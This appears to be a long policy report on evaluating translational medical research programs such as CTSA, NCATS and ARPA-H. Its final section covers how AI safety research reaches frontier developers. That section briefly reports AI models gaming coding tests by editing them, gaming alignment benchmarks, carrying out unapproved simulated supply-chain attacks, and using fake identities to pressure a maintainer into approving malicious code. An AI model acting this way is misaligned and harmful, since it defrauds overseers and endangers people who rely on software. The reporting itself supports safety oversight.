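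Llewellyn and colleagues studied the CTSA program's publications and citations from 2006 to 2016. Park and Vonortas, in *Translational research*, list that work among studies showing that the program increased its recipients' output. A later team from three hubs covered papers up to 2017, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Scope, Influence, and Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2019). That team searched for papers that acknowledged CTSA support. Such a count measures how much research the hubs supported, but it includes papers that researchers would have published without help. *A snapshot of translational research funded by the National Institutes of Health* classified only 5,451 of 40,633 CTSA-funded papers, or 13.4%, as translational.

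The Energy Systems Catapult uses a better method, which compares how much each group changed. Suppose schools that win hubs each ran 100 trials a year before the program and 130 after it, while other schools went from 40 to 60. The hub schools gained 30 trials and the others gained 20, so the program seems to have added ten trials a year at each hub. But the hub schools grew by 30% and the others by 50%, so the program also seems to have slowed their growth. The first calculation assumes that, without the money, hub schools would have added as many trials as the others. The second assumes that they would have grown by the same percentage. The evaluator should choose one assumption before seeing the results, and check it against several years of data from before the awards.

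### Early and late winners

Researchers can compare more similar schools by matching early winners with late ones. The NIH kept adding hubs for several years after the first awards in 2006. A school that won in 2011 probably resembled the 2006 winners more closely than a school that never won did, so its record from 2006 to 2010 gives some idea of how the early winners would have done without a hub.

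This comparison lasts only until the late winners get their money. Five years is long enough to see whether trials start faster, but far too short to see whether patients live longer. The strongest schools may also have won first. Some late winners may have reorganised their research while preparing to apply, which would hide part of the program's effect.

The evaluator also has to avoid comparing newly funded hubs with hubs that already have funding. Suppose each hub's award leads it to add five trials every year. In 2011, a new hub adds five trials and a hub funded since 2006 adds another five. Comparing their growth that year would suggest that the new award had no effect.

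Park and Vonortas made a related comparison of 381 American metropolitan areas over ten years, controlling for population, income, research spending and the presence of large biomedical firms. CTSA funding appeared to slightly increase biomedical patents and NIH grants to small businesses, but it did not increase the number of clinical trials in a region. Regional totals may hide a hub's effect in a city like Boston, where many other institutions run trials. The small-business grants are also a weak sign of success, because a firm can win one without selling anything.

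### Winners and narrow losers

When reviewers score applications and fund them from the top down, the applicants just above and just below the funding cutoff are often almost equally good. If those just above it later do much better than those just below, the award is the likely reason.

This design has too few cases to evaluate whole hubs. Only a handful of applicants fall near the funding cutoff in any round, and a university that loses can apply again. The design works much better for pilot grants and career awards, because many more people apply for them.

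*Impact of the KL2/Catalyst Medical Research Investigator Training (CMeRIT) Program* compares winners of career awards from Harvard's hub with unsuccessful applicants. Among applicants who stayed in clinical and translational research, 47 of 65 winners (72%) later received NIH funding, compared with 105 of 180 unsuccessful applicants (58%). The 14-point difference was barely statistically significant, and the data are consistent with a difference of anywhere from about 1 to 27 points. Winners were also more likely to get one of the NIH's main research grants (45% against 36%), but chance could easily explain that gap. The two groups published at about the same rate.

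The study used all the rejected applicants for whom it had data, including those rejected by a wide margin. The winners seem to have started ahead. Within a year of the decision, 9% of all winners had NIH funding, compared with 2% of rejected applicants, and that was too soon for a career award to have made much difference. The researchers sensibly removed these people from the analysis, but the remaining winners may also have started ahead. Leaving out people who quit research creates a different problem, because one purpose of a career award is to keep people in research.

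A hub can do better by drawing lots, which Comin and colleagues could not do with Fraunhofer's clients. The Georgia hub funds an average of 27 pilot projects a year. Suppose a hub of that size funds its ten best proposals outright and draws lots for the other 17 grants among the next 34 proposals. If 40% of the losers and 60% of the winners go on to win a large grant, the formula from the kidney trial gives the number needed in each group:

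n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 94

Six hubs could reach that number in one year, compared with six years for a single hub. Detecting a smaller difference, 40% versus 50%, would take about 385 proposals in each group, which 23 hubs could supply in a year. The CTSA network's size makes this kind of test unusually cheap, since the hubs would spend the same money on pilots either way. The evaluator could then follow both groups for a decade to see which projects changed medical practice.

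### Matched institutions and matched projects

If a funder neither assigned awards by lottery nor kept the reviewers' scores, an evaluator can compare funded institutions with similar ones that received no award. *Assessing the impact of the NIH CTSA program*, by Liu, Chen and colleagues, used this method to study how many patients enrolled in trials that the institutions themselves sponsored. Enrolment at CTSA sites began to follow a new, higher trend 338 days after the award, while matched institutions showed no such change. The timing makes the result more convincing, since a hub needs some months to hire staff. But the study was published in June 2013, so it covered only the program's early years.

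Liu and colleagues' finding may be compatible with Park and Vonortas's, because a hub could help existing trials find more patients without increasing the number of trials in its region. For a program that aims to get clear answers from trials, additional patients could be more useful than additional trials.

*The rocky road to translational science* (Hak, Lee and Woo, 2023) examined publications from 115 research universities and found no clear sign that a CTSA award led a university to do more translational science. Individual scientists who received direct support had already produced more translational science than their colleagues, and their work did not change significantly afterwards. This is what we would expect if the money went to people because they were already doing the kind of work the program was meant to encourage.

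However, *The rocky road to translational science* defines translational science as basic science with translational features. A hub's statisticians and research nurses mostly help with studies in patients, and the paper's measure would hardly change if they halved the time it took to run a trial. The study is good evidence that CTSA awards did not change the character of basic research, but weak evidence about the hubs' main services.

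Evaluators can also compare people within one university. A conference poster, *The Effects of the CTSA Program on Academic Innovation and Performance*, compared 408 scientists at the University of Illinois at Chicago before and after the university's CTSA award. It reported that the program contributed to academic innovation, especially among hub users who had many collaborators. At Utah's hub, Zang, Greene and colleagues (2018) proposed a more careful design in *Evaluating impact of CTSA usage on research productivity outcomes*. To avoid comparing long-standing users with newcomers, they would group more than 600 faculty members by the year they first used the hub's services, then compare each group with colleagues who had not yet used them. Even this design could credit the hub for work that would have gone well anyway, because researchers often look for a statistician when they have just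 had a promising idea, and no database records how promising it was.

The most informative comparison for NCATS's drug projects may be with the proposals that TRND narrowly rejected. An evaluator could check what had happened to each rejected compound five and ten years later. If other funders took up most of them, TRND's support probably made less difference than its list of INDs suggests. If development of nearly all of them stopped, the case for TRND would be much stronger. NCATS would need to keep its reviewers' scores and the applicants' contact details, which costs very little.

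### Give the effects time

The first national evaluation of the CTSA program came out in 2012, when the oldest hubs were about six years old. Rollins and colleagues report that it found pilot grants to be among the program's most valuable and most frequently used resources. It also recommended following the funded projects for longer and collecting data on their return on investment, such as the share that led to papers. An evaluation this early in the program could show how researchers used the hubs, but little about their effect on patients.

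How long an evaluator should wait also depends on the type of research. NIH (2025) reports that an extra dollar of public spending on basic research stimulates $8.38 of industry research after eight years, while a dollar spent on clinical research stimulates $2.35 after three. An evaluator who checked both after three years could easily conclude that clinical research was the better investment. Both figures measure what companies spend on research, and even at eight years that spending comes before any benefit to patients.

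The remedy is to set a date for each measure in advance. A hub that wants to improve trials could use a schedule like this one.

| Years after the award | What to measure | Reason for concern |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Time from ethics approval to first patient | No faster than in the comparison group |
| 3–5 | Share of trials that enrol enough patients | Trials start sooner but still fail to recruit |
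| 5–10 | Trials that settle a medical question | Most results are too uncertain to use |
| Over 10 | Changes in treatment and in patients' health | Doctors ignore clear results |

An early measure is useful only if it predicts a later one. If the hubs that start trials fastest finish no more of them than other hubs do, the funder should stop rewarding speed. Comparing projects also requires following them for the same length of time, which is why NCATS's approvals cannot simply be divided by its INDs.

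### Divide the credit

Several funders can each claim the same success, as with vamorolone. Dividing the credit in proportion to spending avoids double counting but can badly undervalue early work. If an agency spent $2 million on a toxicology study that rescued a drug, and a company later spent $98 million on the drug, the agency would get 2% of the credit for a drug that might not exist without the study.

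A better estimate is based on how much the agency changed the chance of success. Suppose a drug had a 30% chance of reaching patients without the agency and a 50% chance with it. The agency then deserves credit for 20 percentage points, or two-fifths of the expected benefit. The other partners can make the same calculation, and if each was essential, their shares will add up to more than 100%. A funder can still use a share to judge one contributor, but nobody should add the shares to get a total for the whole system.

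Rollins and colleagues report that Georgia's hub awarded almost $14.6 million in pilot grants between 2007 and 2020. Of 358 pilots, 82 led to 132 further grants worth more than $145 million, which they describe as a return of more than 10 to 1. They also studied 16 pilots in detail, chosen to cover a range of grant sizes, researchers and types of work. Those 16 cost $812,067 and led to $23.4 million in further grants, a return of 29 to 1. They were older and had had more time to attract money, which may explain part of the gap, but the gap shows how much a few selected cases can differ from the whole program.

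The study had no comparison group. If the same researchers would have won 80% of the later money without a pilot, the pilots brought in $29 million, and the return falls to about 2 to 1. A follow-on grant also pays for more research and does not itself benefit patients. The grant benefits a university in Georgia, but when the money comes from the NIH's fixed budget, an applicant elsewhere goes without. A national evaluator should count only how much better the Georgia project was than the one it displaced.

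### Where a ratio of 10.9 comes from

In May 2026 Matthew Hall told NCATS's advisory council that an independent analysis had found that the centre's Therapeutic Development Branch, which prepares drug candidates for human trials, had a total economic impact of $2.45 billion from 2012 to 2024. According to the analysis, the branch also supported more than 12,600 jobs and saved an average of 3.6 years. The minutes also give a "cost-to-benefit ratio" of 10.9 but not the method behind it. If the ratio is impact divided by cost, the cost was about $225 million.

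The analysis probably came from a contract that NCATS (2024) advertised in September 2024. The branch wanted a specialist firm to measure its effects on the economy, research and healthcare since 2010, and its leaders planned to use the results to help set priorities. The firm may have worked independently, but the branch commissioned a study of itself. The results Hall presented start in 2012 rather than 2010. If the firm left out the costs of 2010 and 2011 but counted later benefits from projects that began in those years, the ratio is too high.

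Jobs and "total economic impact" are typical results of an input-output model, which traces spending from one part of the economy to another. *An NIH investment in health equity*, a study of a research centre in Flint, Michigan, explains the three effects that these models add together. The direct effect is the centre's own spending. The indirect effect is what its suppliers spend to meet its orders, and the induced effect is what employees spend from their wages.

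A simplified version shows how the total grows. Suppose everyone who receives a dollar spends 61 cents of it within the area that the model covers. Each dollar from the agency then produces:

1 + 0.61 + 0.61² + 0.61³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.61) ≈ $2.56

That is close to a published figure for the whole NIH. The advocacy group United for Medical Research calculated that $36.58 billion in NIH grants generated $94.15 billion in economic activity in 2025, or $2.57 per grant dollar, and supported 390,863 jobs, according to Fierce Biotech's *Despite delays, NIH grants generated a 250% return on $36.6B investment*. The group's calculation for the previous year used a regional model from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, a federal statistics agency, according to Fierce Biotech's *NIH grants powered $94B in economic activity in 2024*.

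At $2.57 per dollar, the branch's $225 million would have generated about $580 million, so the remaining $1.9 billion must come from something else. The firm may have included money that partners later spent on the drugs. If partners spent another $730 million and the firm applied the same multiplier to everything, the total would be $2.45 billion. Spending on that scale would also support about 10,200 jobs at the NIH-wide rate, which is not far from 12,600. This is a guess at the method, but if it is right, the analysis counted the partners' costs as benefits, and even money a company spent on a failed trial would have raised the ratio.

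The firm could instead have counted sales. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Real Returns on NIH's Intramural Research* estimates that American sales of products based on NIH scientists' inventions supported an average of 36,600 full-time jobs a year from 2001 to 2021. Sales are better evidence than spending because someone wanted the product. But sales figures depend on price, so an expensive drug that helps a little can count for more than a cheap one that helps a lot.

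None of these figures shows that patients benefited. If the branch pays a contractor $2 million to test a compound, an input-output model estimates the same number of jobs whether the compound proves poisonous or cures a disease. Some studies explicitly limit their outcomes to income and jobs, including *A macroeconomic assessment of the impact of medical research expenditure*, which applied such a model to Oxford's Biomedical Research Centre. Input-output models also leave out what else the government could have done with the money. If the NIH had given the $225 million to other laboratories, their staff and suppliers would have spent it too.

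Hall reported an average fiscal impact of $13.8 million a year. If that means tax revenue, the government got back about $179 million over 13 years, less than the $225 million in reported costs. The analysis may also have left out some of the branch's costs, because $225 million averages only about $17 million a year, and TRND, one of the branch's programs, had $24 million in 2011 alone.

The 3.6 years saved could be the most important result, because it might describe a benefit to patients. An evaluator would need to know which stages the firm timed and which projects it used for comparison. Suppose a successful drug reaches 500 patients 3.6 years sooner, and each year of treatment gives a patient an extra tenth of a year in good health. The time saved would add 500 × 0.1 × 3.6, or 180, years of good health. For a drug that fails, saving time saves money and perhaps spares people some disappointment,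 but it does not make anyone healthier. The average should therefore be calculated separately for approved drugs and for the rest.

### What to require before calling an institution effective

A funder should not call a translational institution effective until an evaluator can produce all of the following:

- a target that the institution published before the results came in, with a date and a result that would have counted as failure
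- at least one measure of what doctors, patients or other users did differently, besides counts of papers, grants and partnerships
- a comparison group that the evaluator chose in advance, with data showing how both groups were changing before the money arrived
- results for every project that started, including the abandoned ones, after the same length of follow-up
- the full cost, including what partners spent, and a description of what each partner did
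- enough of the method and data for someone with no stake in the result to repeat the analysis

An institution that cannot yet meet this standard is unproven, but it may still be effective. For the CTSA program, Liu and colleagues' enrolment study comes closest to meeting it, but the study supports only the narrow claim that early hubs helped trials find patients. Closing a young institution for lack of ten-year results would be unfair, but a funder can reasonably refuse to expand one that has made no arrangements to collect them.

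Good evaluation need not be expensive. In 1970, Congress amended the law on public health programs to set aside 1% of funds for evaluation, according to Molldrem and colleagues. The same share of the CTSA budget would be about $6.3 million a year. NCATS could begin with the next round of pilot grants by asking two dozen hubs to choose by lottery among the proposals they find hardest to rank.

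## How translational institutions go wrong

An evaluation can show that an institution has made little difference without showing why. Critics of translational science have offered six general explanations, and each suggests something overseers can check, often years before data on patients' health are available.

### Solving the wrong problem

If most drugs fail because nobody understands the disease well enough, an institution that speeds up development will mainly produce failures sooner. Joyner, Paneth and Ioannidis made a broad version of this argument in *What Happens When Underperforming Big Ideas in Research Become Entrenched?* (2016). They wrote that researchers had for decades expected deeper knowledge of genes and cells, combined with information technology, to transform health. They linked about $15 billion of the $26 billion that the NIH spent on outside research in 2016 to terms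 such as "gene" and "stem cells". They examined eight ideas of this kind, six of which Collins had set out in 1999, and concluded that none had measurably reduced deaths or illness in the American population.

Much of the biology had turned out more complicated than expected. Collins had predicted that a few DNA variants would largely explain common diseases, but each disease seems to involve hundreds or even tens of thousands. In one randomised trial, choosing cancer drugs by the molecular profile of patients' tumours did not delay the disease's progress. Some findings are also wrong, and good toxicology work cannot rescue a drug that depends on one. Over a decade, scientists at the drug company Amgen tried to repeat 53 landmark studies on cancer and blood disorders and succeeded with six, according to GAO's *Biomedical Research* (2024).

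Austin's reading of medical history is a partial answer. If most successful translation began in clinics and the explanations came later, doctors can sometimes help patients before anyone understands the biology. Insel's figures supply another answer. He attributed about a third of failures to toxicity that existing tests had missed. Suppose 100 drugs enter human trials, 10 succeed, 30 prove toxic and 60 fail for other reasons. If a perfect toxicity test kept those 30 out and companies replaced them with other drugs that passed it, the 100 trials would produce about 14 successes instead of 10. This is a large gain for one laboratory test, but about 86 drugs would still fail.

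Some big ideas also need more time than their critics allow. Joyner and colleagues pointed out that sickle cell disease still had no targeted therapy sixty years after scientists found its genetic cause. In December 2023 the FDA approved two gene therapies for it. Each costs more than $2 million per patient, which supports the critics' other complaint that such treatments are too expensive to help many people.

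Joyner and colleagues wanted assessors with no professional stake in a line of research to check regularly whether it had delivered the promised health benefits, and at what cost. Funders would then close programs that fell short and help their scientists move to other work. This is good advice for a translational institution, but the assessors need a separate deadline for each kind of research, since a verdict on sickle cell gene therapy in 2016, for example, would have come seven years too early.

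An overseer can test whether an institution is working on the main obstacle by recording why each drug candidate failed. If candidates pass toxicology and manufacturing on schedule but then do nothing for patients, the institution is good at steps that were not the main obstacle. It should spend more on checking drug targets, or the money should go to basic research instead.

### Treating research as a pipeline

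Discoveries can start with patients, although the phrase "from bench to bedside" suggests that they start in a laboratory and move one way. In 2008 doctors in Bordeaux reported that they had given propranolol, an old heart drug, to a child with a heart problem, and that a large benign growth of blood vessels on the child's face began to soften and fade the next day. The drug became a standard treatment for such growths. No laboratory had proposed this use, so a funder that looked only for laboratory findings to take forward would have had nothing to support.

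Hardly anyone defends the straight-line picture. Austin doesn't defend it, and *Conflicts of interest in translational research* (2004) already described a move beyond the "sequential" model. The picture persists mainly in funding rules. A funder that scored projects by how far they advanced from T0 to T4 would have given GLP-1 research a lower score when it went back from patients to the laboratory.

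Stages do have a use. A regulator has good reason to want animal toxicology before the first human dose, whatever order the ideas came in. But even the sequence of human trials may change, as the US health department is considering ending the traditional system of trial phases, according to *HHS kicks off new programs to speed clinical trials* (Jensen, 2026).

The danger is greatest for a preclinical team like TRND, which starts with a compound and aims for an IND. CTSA hubs and British hospital centres work close to patients, so they can more easily follow up a doctor's odd observation. An overseer should count how many projects began with such an observation and how many went back to an earlier stage with the funder's approval. If both numbers are zero after several years, the rules are probably keeping good projects out.

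### Old work under a new name

When a government sets aside money for translation, researchers have a reason to describe their existing work as translational. Robinson (2020), in *Why translational medicine is, in fact, “new,” why this matters*, noted that the field had produced many new departments, buildings and terms but no new theories or concepts. He still considered the field new because of its commercial and financial arrangements.

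The American programs show good evidence of continuity with earlier ones. Existing programs supplied 98% of NCATS's first budget, and some of the old General Clinical Research Centers successfully applied to become CTSA hubs. Molldrem and colleagues report that the 2012 national evaluation, carried out by the consulting firm Westat, found that the CTSA program had encouraged many of the changes associated with it but had not initiated them. Hak, Lee and Woo likewise found no significant change in the work of the scientists CTSA supported directly.

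Word counts can't establish how common relabelling is. Joyner and colleagues found that articles identified with gene therapy increased by 874% between 1994 and 2014, while all articles in the same database increased by 175%. Some of the difference must come from new research, and some may come from researchers choosing a fashionable term.

A new name can also come with a real change, as it did when hubs replaced the old research wards. SMART IRB had no close equivalent before the CTSA program.

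To detect relabelling, a funder can adapt a tool that NIH staff use to find duplicate grants. The tool compares the text of applications and awards. According to GAO, NIH staff compared about 47,000 awards from fiscal year 2018 with one another, found six possible duplicates, and ended one grant because the same investigator already had another for overlapping work. To find relabelled work, the funder should instead compare each proposal with what the same team did over the previous five years.

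Text matching will miss a proposal that describes old work in new words, so the funder also needs to compare the staff, methods and planned measurements, which are harder to disguise. Suppose a laboratory that studies how a protein damages mouse kidneys applies for money to "advance a renal target towards the clinic". If the same three people will use the same mice and measure the same damage, the award will fund more of the old research. Hiring a chemist and planning to find a safe dose of a compound would mean the work has changed.

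The funder could also remove the dates and the word "translational" from a team's old and new plans, then ask reviewers which plan is new. If they can't tell, the team should have to explain what the new money is for. The reviewers would need a detailed checklist, as CTSA staff did when they classified papers.

### Evaluation as self-justification

In a study of CTSA metrics in *Science & Technology Studies*, Molldrem and colleagues argue that evaluation, besides measuring translational science, gave the field routines, shared language and evidence of its worth to show Congress. They call this "the evaluative way".

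They based the argument on policy documents, evaluation reports and journal articles from 2005 to 2023. For several months they met weekly to read and annotate the material, looking for moments when someone with authority changed the program's evaluation priorities. This gave them five overlapping periods:

- From 2005 to 2011, hubs evaluated themselves and took part in Westat's national evaluation.
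- From 2010 to 2012, the dispute over NCATS led Congress to ask for an outside review of CTSA.
- From 2012 to 2014, the review and NCATS's response to it produced a plan for common metrics.
- From 2015 to 2022, every hub had to work with those metrics.
- Since 2022, hubs have again largely designed their own evaluations.

Their best evidence comes from the fourth period. NCATS adopted a management method called Results-Based Accountability, which one firm had an exclusive licence to offer in the United States. Each hub had to set up a team with five defined roles, learn special scorecard software and write plans to "turn the curve" on its results. This work served only three metrics, one of which was the length of ethics reviews. NCATS tested others but never fully introduced them. When NCATS announced the end of the scheme in 2021, it called the scheme a success partly for creating a culture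 of using data across the program, though a shorter average ethics review would have been better evidence.

The study is less convincing about how evaluation affected funding. The researchers started from the view, common in their discipline, that measuring something helps to create it, and they looked for periods in the history of CTSA evaluation rather than for cases that would contradict that view. Congress might have kept funding CTSA because universities in many states wanted the money, whatever the metrics showed. The researchers also work at a university with a hub, and a CTSA award supported the paper. They therefore have both inside knowledge of the program and a stake in it, though their conclusions are not flattering to it.

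Any agency that spends public money has to account for it, and evaluators who know nothing about clinical trials would do the job badly. NCATS could not have refused Congress's request for better evidence on CTSA. Not all evaluations favour the program, as Hak, Lee and Woo's results show.

An overseer should ask for a list of decisions that evaluations changed, especially any that lost the institution money or staff. A healthy institution will have closed a service or dropped a project because of poor results. It is a bad sign if each evaluation ends with a call for better metrics, or if annual reports describe evaluation training as an achievement. The overseer should also choose and pay at least one evaluator directly.

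### Commercial aims in public research

In *The Market in Mind* (2019), Mark Robinson examines the role of commerce in translational neuroscience, which tries to turn brain research into drugs, diagnostics and devices. He did fieldwork in 2010 among neurobiologists, venture capitalists and patent lawyers. According to Morales's *Review of The Market in Mind*, Robinson thinks drug companies cut their losses by leaving the riskiest early research to universities. Public money then pays for the failures, and companies buy the research that succeeds. On this view, translational neuroscience is a form of finance as well as a science, and researchers start to choose questions that might lead to a product.

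Others have found similar pressure elsewhere. Caulfield and Ogbogu (2015), in *The commercialization of university-based research*, cite growing evidence that the push to commercialise is associated with hype, premature use of research results and loss of public trust. *Optimising Translational Research Opportunities*, a systematic review of scientists' opinions, covers several studies in which scientists felt that they and their institutions were becoming more entrepreneurial. In one, researchers saw the patients of publicly funded hospitals as a resource that could attract drug companies.

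The case for working with companies is that patients need someone to make and sell the treatment. *So, You Think You Have an Idea*, a guide for academic inventors, describes acquisition by a large company as the most likely route to market. Semaglutide reached patients because a company spent years improving it. But the guide warns that an invention has to fit the buyer's existing business, a concern close to Robinson's.

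Public funding does not guarantee sound research either. *The commercialization of the biomedical sciences* argues that industry money damages research through biases that can affect any study, whoever pays for it. A university scientist who needs a positive result to win the next grant also has a motive to exaggerate. If this is right, funders should require sound methods from everyone instead of treating industry money as the problem. Requiring sound methods would not address Robinson's complaint about which questions researchers choose to study.

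Researchers at translational centres disagree about what the centres are for. Murray (2023) did fieldwork at centres in Saint John and San Francisco, where some people saw translation as another way to commercialise research and others hoped it would give local communities more say over medicine.

The evidence on whether commercial values guide NCATS is mixed. NCATS restarted an abandoned therapy for methylmalonic acidemia, which a body run on commercial values would not have done. But its TRND program has asked applicants how likely an outside organisation was to adopt their drug, which favours drugs that someone can sell. Robinson's fieldwork can't resolve this question because he did it before NCATS existed.

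An overseer can look at the projects an institution turned down. If reviewers often liked the science but rejected the project for lack of a buyer, the institution is choosing projects by their commercial value. The overseer should also check for projects that nobody can sell, such as trials of an old, cheap drug or of a better order for giving existing treatments. Britain's PROFILE trial in Crohn's disease was one such project.

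Researchers' own finances can also create conflicts. *Conflicts of interest in translational research* points out that cash consulting fees are easier to manage than shares, which give a researcher a long-term interest in the company's success.

### Adding another institution

A government that is unhappy with an institution can reform it, close it or create another. Creating another is often easiest, because nobody loses a budget. Critics fear that this produces several agencies with similar missions, and the newest American example is the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H).

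The Biden administration asked for $6.5 billion to start ARPA-H. Congress gave it $1 billion in 2022 and $1.5 billion in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H)* (2023). ARPA-H's funding was still $1.5 billion in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* (2026). That is almost five times what NCATS has left after paying for CTSA.

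The agency copies DARPA, and differs from NCATS in purpose and in how it chooses projects.

| | NCATS | ARPA-H |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Remove obstacles that many projects share, and move some treatments forward | Pursue breakthroughs that ordinary research funding and companies could not readily achieve |
| Who chooses projects | Peer reviewers for grants, staff for drug projects | Program managers on three-year terms, renewable once |
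| Usual support | Long awards to hubs, and in-house drug development | Agreements with milestones, which managers can end early |
| 2026 budget | $942 million | $1.5 billion |

Congress placed ARPA-H within the NIH for administrative purposes but tried to keep it independent. Its director reports to the health secretary, its offices can't be on the NIH campus, and it generally can't hire anyone who worked at the NIH in the previous three years. Supporters of ARPA-H thought NIH peer reviewers were too cautious to fund risky projects, and DARPA's early support for mRNA vaccine technology made the DARPA model look attractive.

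NCATS and ARPA-H nevertheless overlap considerably. Both develop tools for many diseases, and TRND, like ARPA-H, sets milestones and ends projects that miss them. ARPA-H's founders said it would take on work so broad that no single company could capture the benefit, much like the case Collins made for NCATS in 2011. Collins called ARPA-H "like NCATS on steroids". In October 2026, ARPA-H launched SURPASS to remove barriers that slow clinical trials, according to The Cancer Letter's *ARPA-H launches SURPASS program to accelerate clinical trials* (2026). The CTSA program's Trial Innovation Network has worked on the same problem since 2016.

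Before ARPA-H existed, the Congressional Research Service pointed out in a briefing that NCATS already had some features of the DARPA model, and that members of Congress had asked whether the proposed agency would replicate NIH work. Another of its papers raised the possibility of consolidating existing programs. In 2023, current and former NCATS leaders, companies and patient groups formed the NCATS Alliance to defend the centre's funding, at least partly in response to ARPA-H.

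But it is hard to show that Congress created ARPA-H out of disappointment with NCATS. ARPA-H's supporters complained mainly about peer review across the NIH. NCATS also never had much chance to try the DARPA approach, because its Cures Acceleration Network had flexible contracting powers but started with only a tenth of the money requested. A decade later, nobody could say whether that design had failed or had been too small to test.

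A second body can be useful if it funds projects that the first would reject. Amgen's failed replications suggest that some duplication is also worth paying for. Congress required an interagency committee to coordinate ARPA-H's work, and a GAO review every four years that can recommend merging or ending duplicate programs. ARPA-H made 22 awards worth $387 million between August and December 2023, but the committee did not meet until November. GAO asked for a final charter that explained how members would share information. ARPA-H replied with an unsigned draft that did not explain this, and considered the matter closed. GAO had found a risk of duplication but had not identified an ARPA-H project that duplicated another.

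An overseer could take twenty of the new body's awards and ask staff at the existing agency how many they could have funded under their own rules, given the money. If they could have funded fifteen, the government has mostly paid for a second administration. Before it creates a new body, the government should also have to say which existing program will shrink, or why none should.

### Which criticisms have evidence behind them

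The evidence is strongest for relabelling. NCATS's first budget and Hak, Lee and Woo's study both show old work continuing with new funding, although neither provides much evidence on whether the hubs' services improved. The overlap between ARPA-H and NCATS is also well documented. The idea that disappointment with one body leads governments to create the next is still a guess about motives.

Critics who blame the biology for failed treatments have good evidence that it explains many of the failures. They have not shown that a translational institution can't help, and the toxicity figures suggest that it can help somewhat. Molldrem and colleagues document how evaluation spread through the CTSA program, but their claim that evaluation helped sustain the program's funding is an interpretation.

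Many scientists report commercial pressure, but the studies that record it do not separate the effect of translational institutions from pressure that universities already faced. The complaint about pipelines has the least evidence. The history of medicine supports the critics, but their claim that funding by stages loses useful discoveries rests on argument and individual cases.

An overseer with little time should start by comparing teams' new plans with their old ones and recording why projects failed. The institution should already have the records needed for both checks, and either check can change how it spends next year's budget.

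## Who already carries AI safety research to frontier developers

Thousands of hospitals can deliver a new medical treatment, but only a handful of companies can apply a new method for making advanced AI safer, because only they train the most capable general-purpose models. These companies, called frontier developers, include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They do a great deal of safety research themselves, and several outside bodies test their models, write testing software, pay for research or train researchers. The developers and these outside bodies therefore already do some of the work of a translational institution.

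### From a published result to regular use

A developer has adopted a safety technique when it regularly uses the technique to train models, test them or decide whether to release them. Citing the paper or trying the technique once doesn't count.

Suppose a university group writes a program that detects when a model has cheated on a coding task, for instance by editing the test meant to check its work. The group tries the program on a small model that anyone can download. The program wrongly flags 20 of 2,000 honest solutions, or 1%, and the researchers read all 20.

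Before using the program, a developer has to test it on its own largest models, which may cheat in ways the small model never did. False alarms also become a bigger problem. If a training run produces 50 million honest solutions, a 1% error rate means 500,000 false alarms, too many for anyone to read. The developer then has to decide how to use the flags. If each flag automatically lowers the model's score, training may teach the model to cheat in ways the program misses. If flags only inform the decision to release the model, managers need to agree beforehand how much cheating would delay a release. Someone also has to check whether the program still works on each new model.

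Drug developers have less trouble with that last step because molecules don't change over time or in response to a toxicity test. Semaglutide is the same molecule it was in 2017. An AI safety technique, however, can stop working as models change or attackers adapt. For example, researchers at FAR.AI, a non-profit in Berkeley, and their collaborators found strategies that reliably beat KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human. KataGo's developers trained it against such attacks, but the researchers found new ones that beat it.

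It can also be hard to tell whether a technique works. Researchers running a drug trial can count strokes or deaths, but Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Developers publish scores on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as people intend, but Cotra says it is hard to know whether training just taught the models to game them. Cotra also worries that plans for outsiders to verify and audit developers' safety are advancing faster than the science. An intermediary may therefore have to develop the measurements as well as deliver the technique.

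### Where the research comes from

Safety researchers employed by a developer have the most direct way to get their work adopted, because they can work on unreleased models and talk to the people who train them. University researchers mostly use models they can download or reach through a paid service, so they rarely see how a frontier model changes during training. Some independent groups and government institutes have agreements with developers that give them more access.

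Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues found that medical discoveries with a company author reached human testing faster. If AI developers' own techniques were also adopted faster, that would not prove that working inside the company helps, because its researchers can choose problems their employer already wants solved.

Researchers also bring techniques to developers when they change jobs. MATS, a training program that began in 2021, pairs people new to AI safety with experienced mentors, some of whom work at developers. Some of its alumni later join those companies, bringing practical knowledge that papers leave out, as Fraunhofer's researchers do when they move to industry.

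Hiring by developers can also create conflicts of interest for outside evaluators. In 2026 a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, assessed Anthropic. One member had discussed a role at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

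### Government institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute is a taxpayer-funded directorate of the government's science department. It studies what advanced models can do, develops ways to reduce the risks and works directly with developers, including Google DeepMind, with which it has a research agreement. In September 2026 the institute reported on GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model. In simulations, the model carried out supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) without approval, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such a finding gives a developer a specific fault to work on, but publishing it doesn't show that the developer fixed it.

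The institute also funds other people's research. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a grant program of about £15 million whose partners included Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. If a grant produces a promising technique, someone still has to try it on a frontier model. Having developers among the partners may help, because they can hear about results early.

Testing powerful models carries risks. Bot Mutiny reports Anthropic's statement that its model Claude Mythos 5, during one of the institute's tests, used fake identities to pressure the real maintainer of a software project into approving malicious code. The institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm. Any outside body that gets access to such models therefore needs secure computers and people who know how to contain a test.

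The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was called the US AI Safety Institute for about a year and a half, until the government renamed it in June 2025. That September, OpenAI reported that the centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which uses a computer on a person's behalf, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. This is unusually clear evidence that outside work changed a developer's product. But security flaws are the easiest kind of finding to pass on, because the developer wants to know about them and can often fix them without retraining the model.

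### Independent groups and an industry fund

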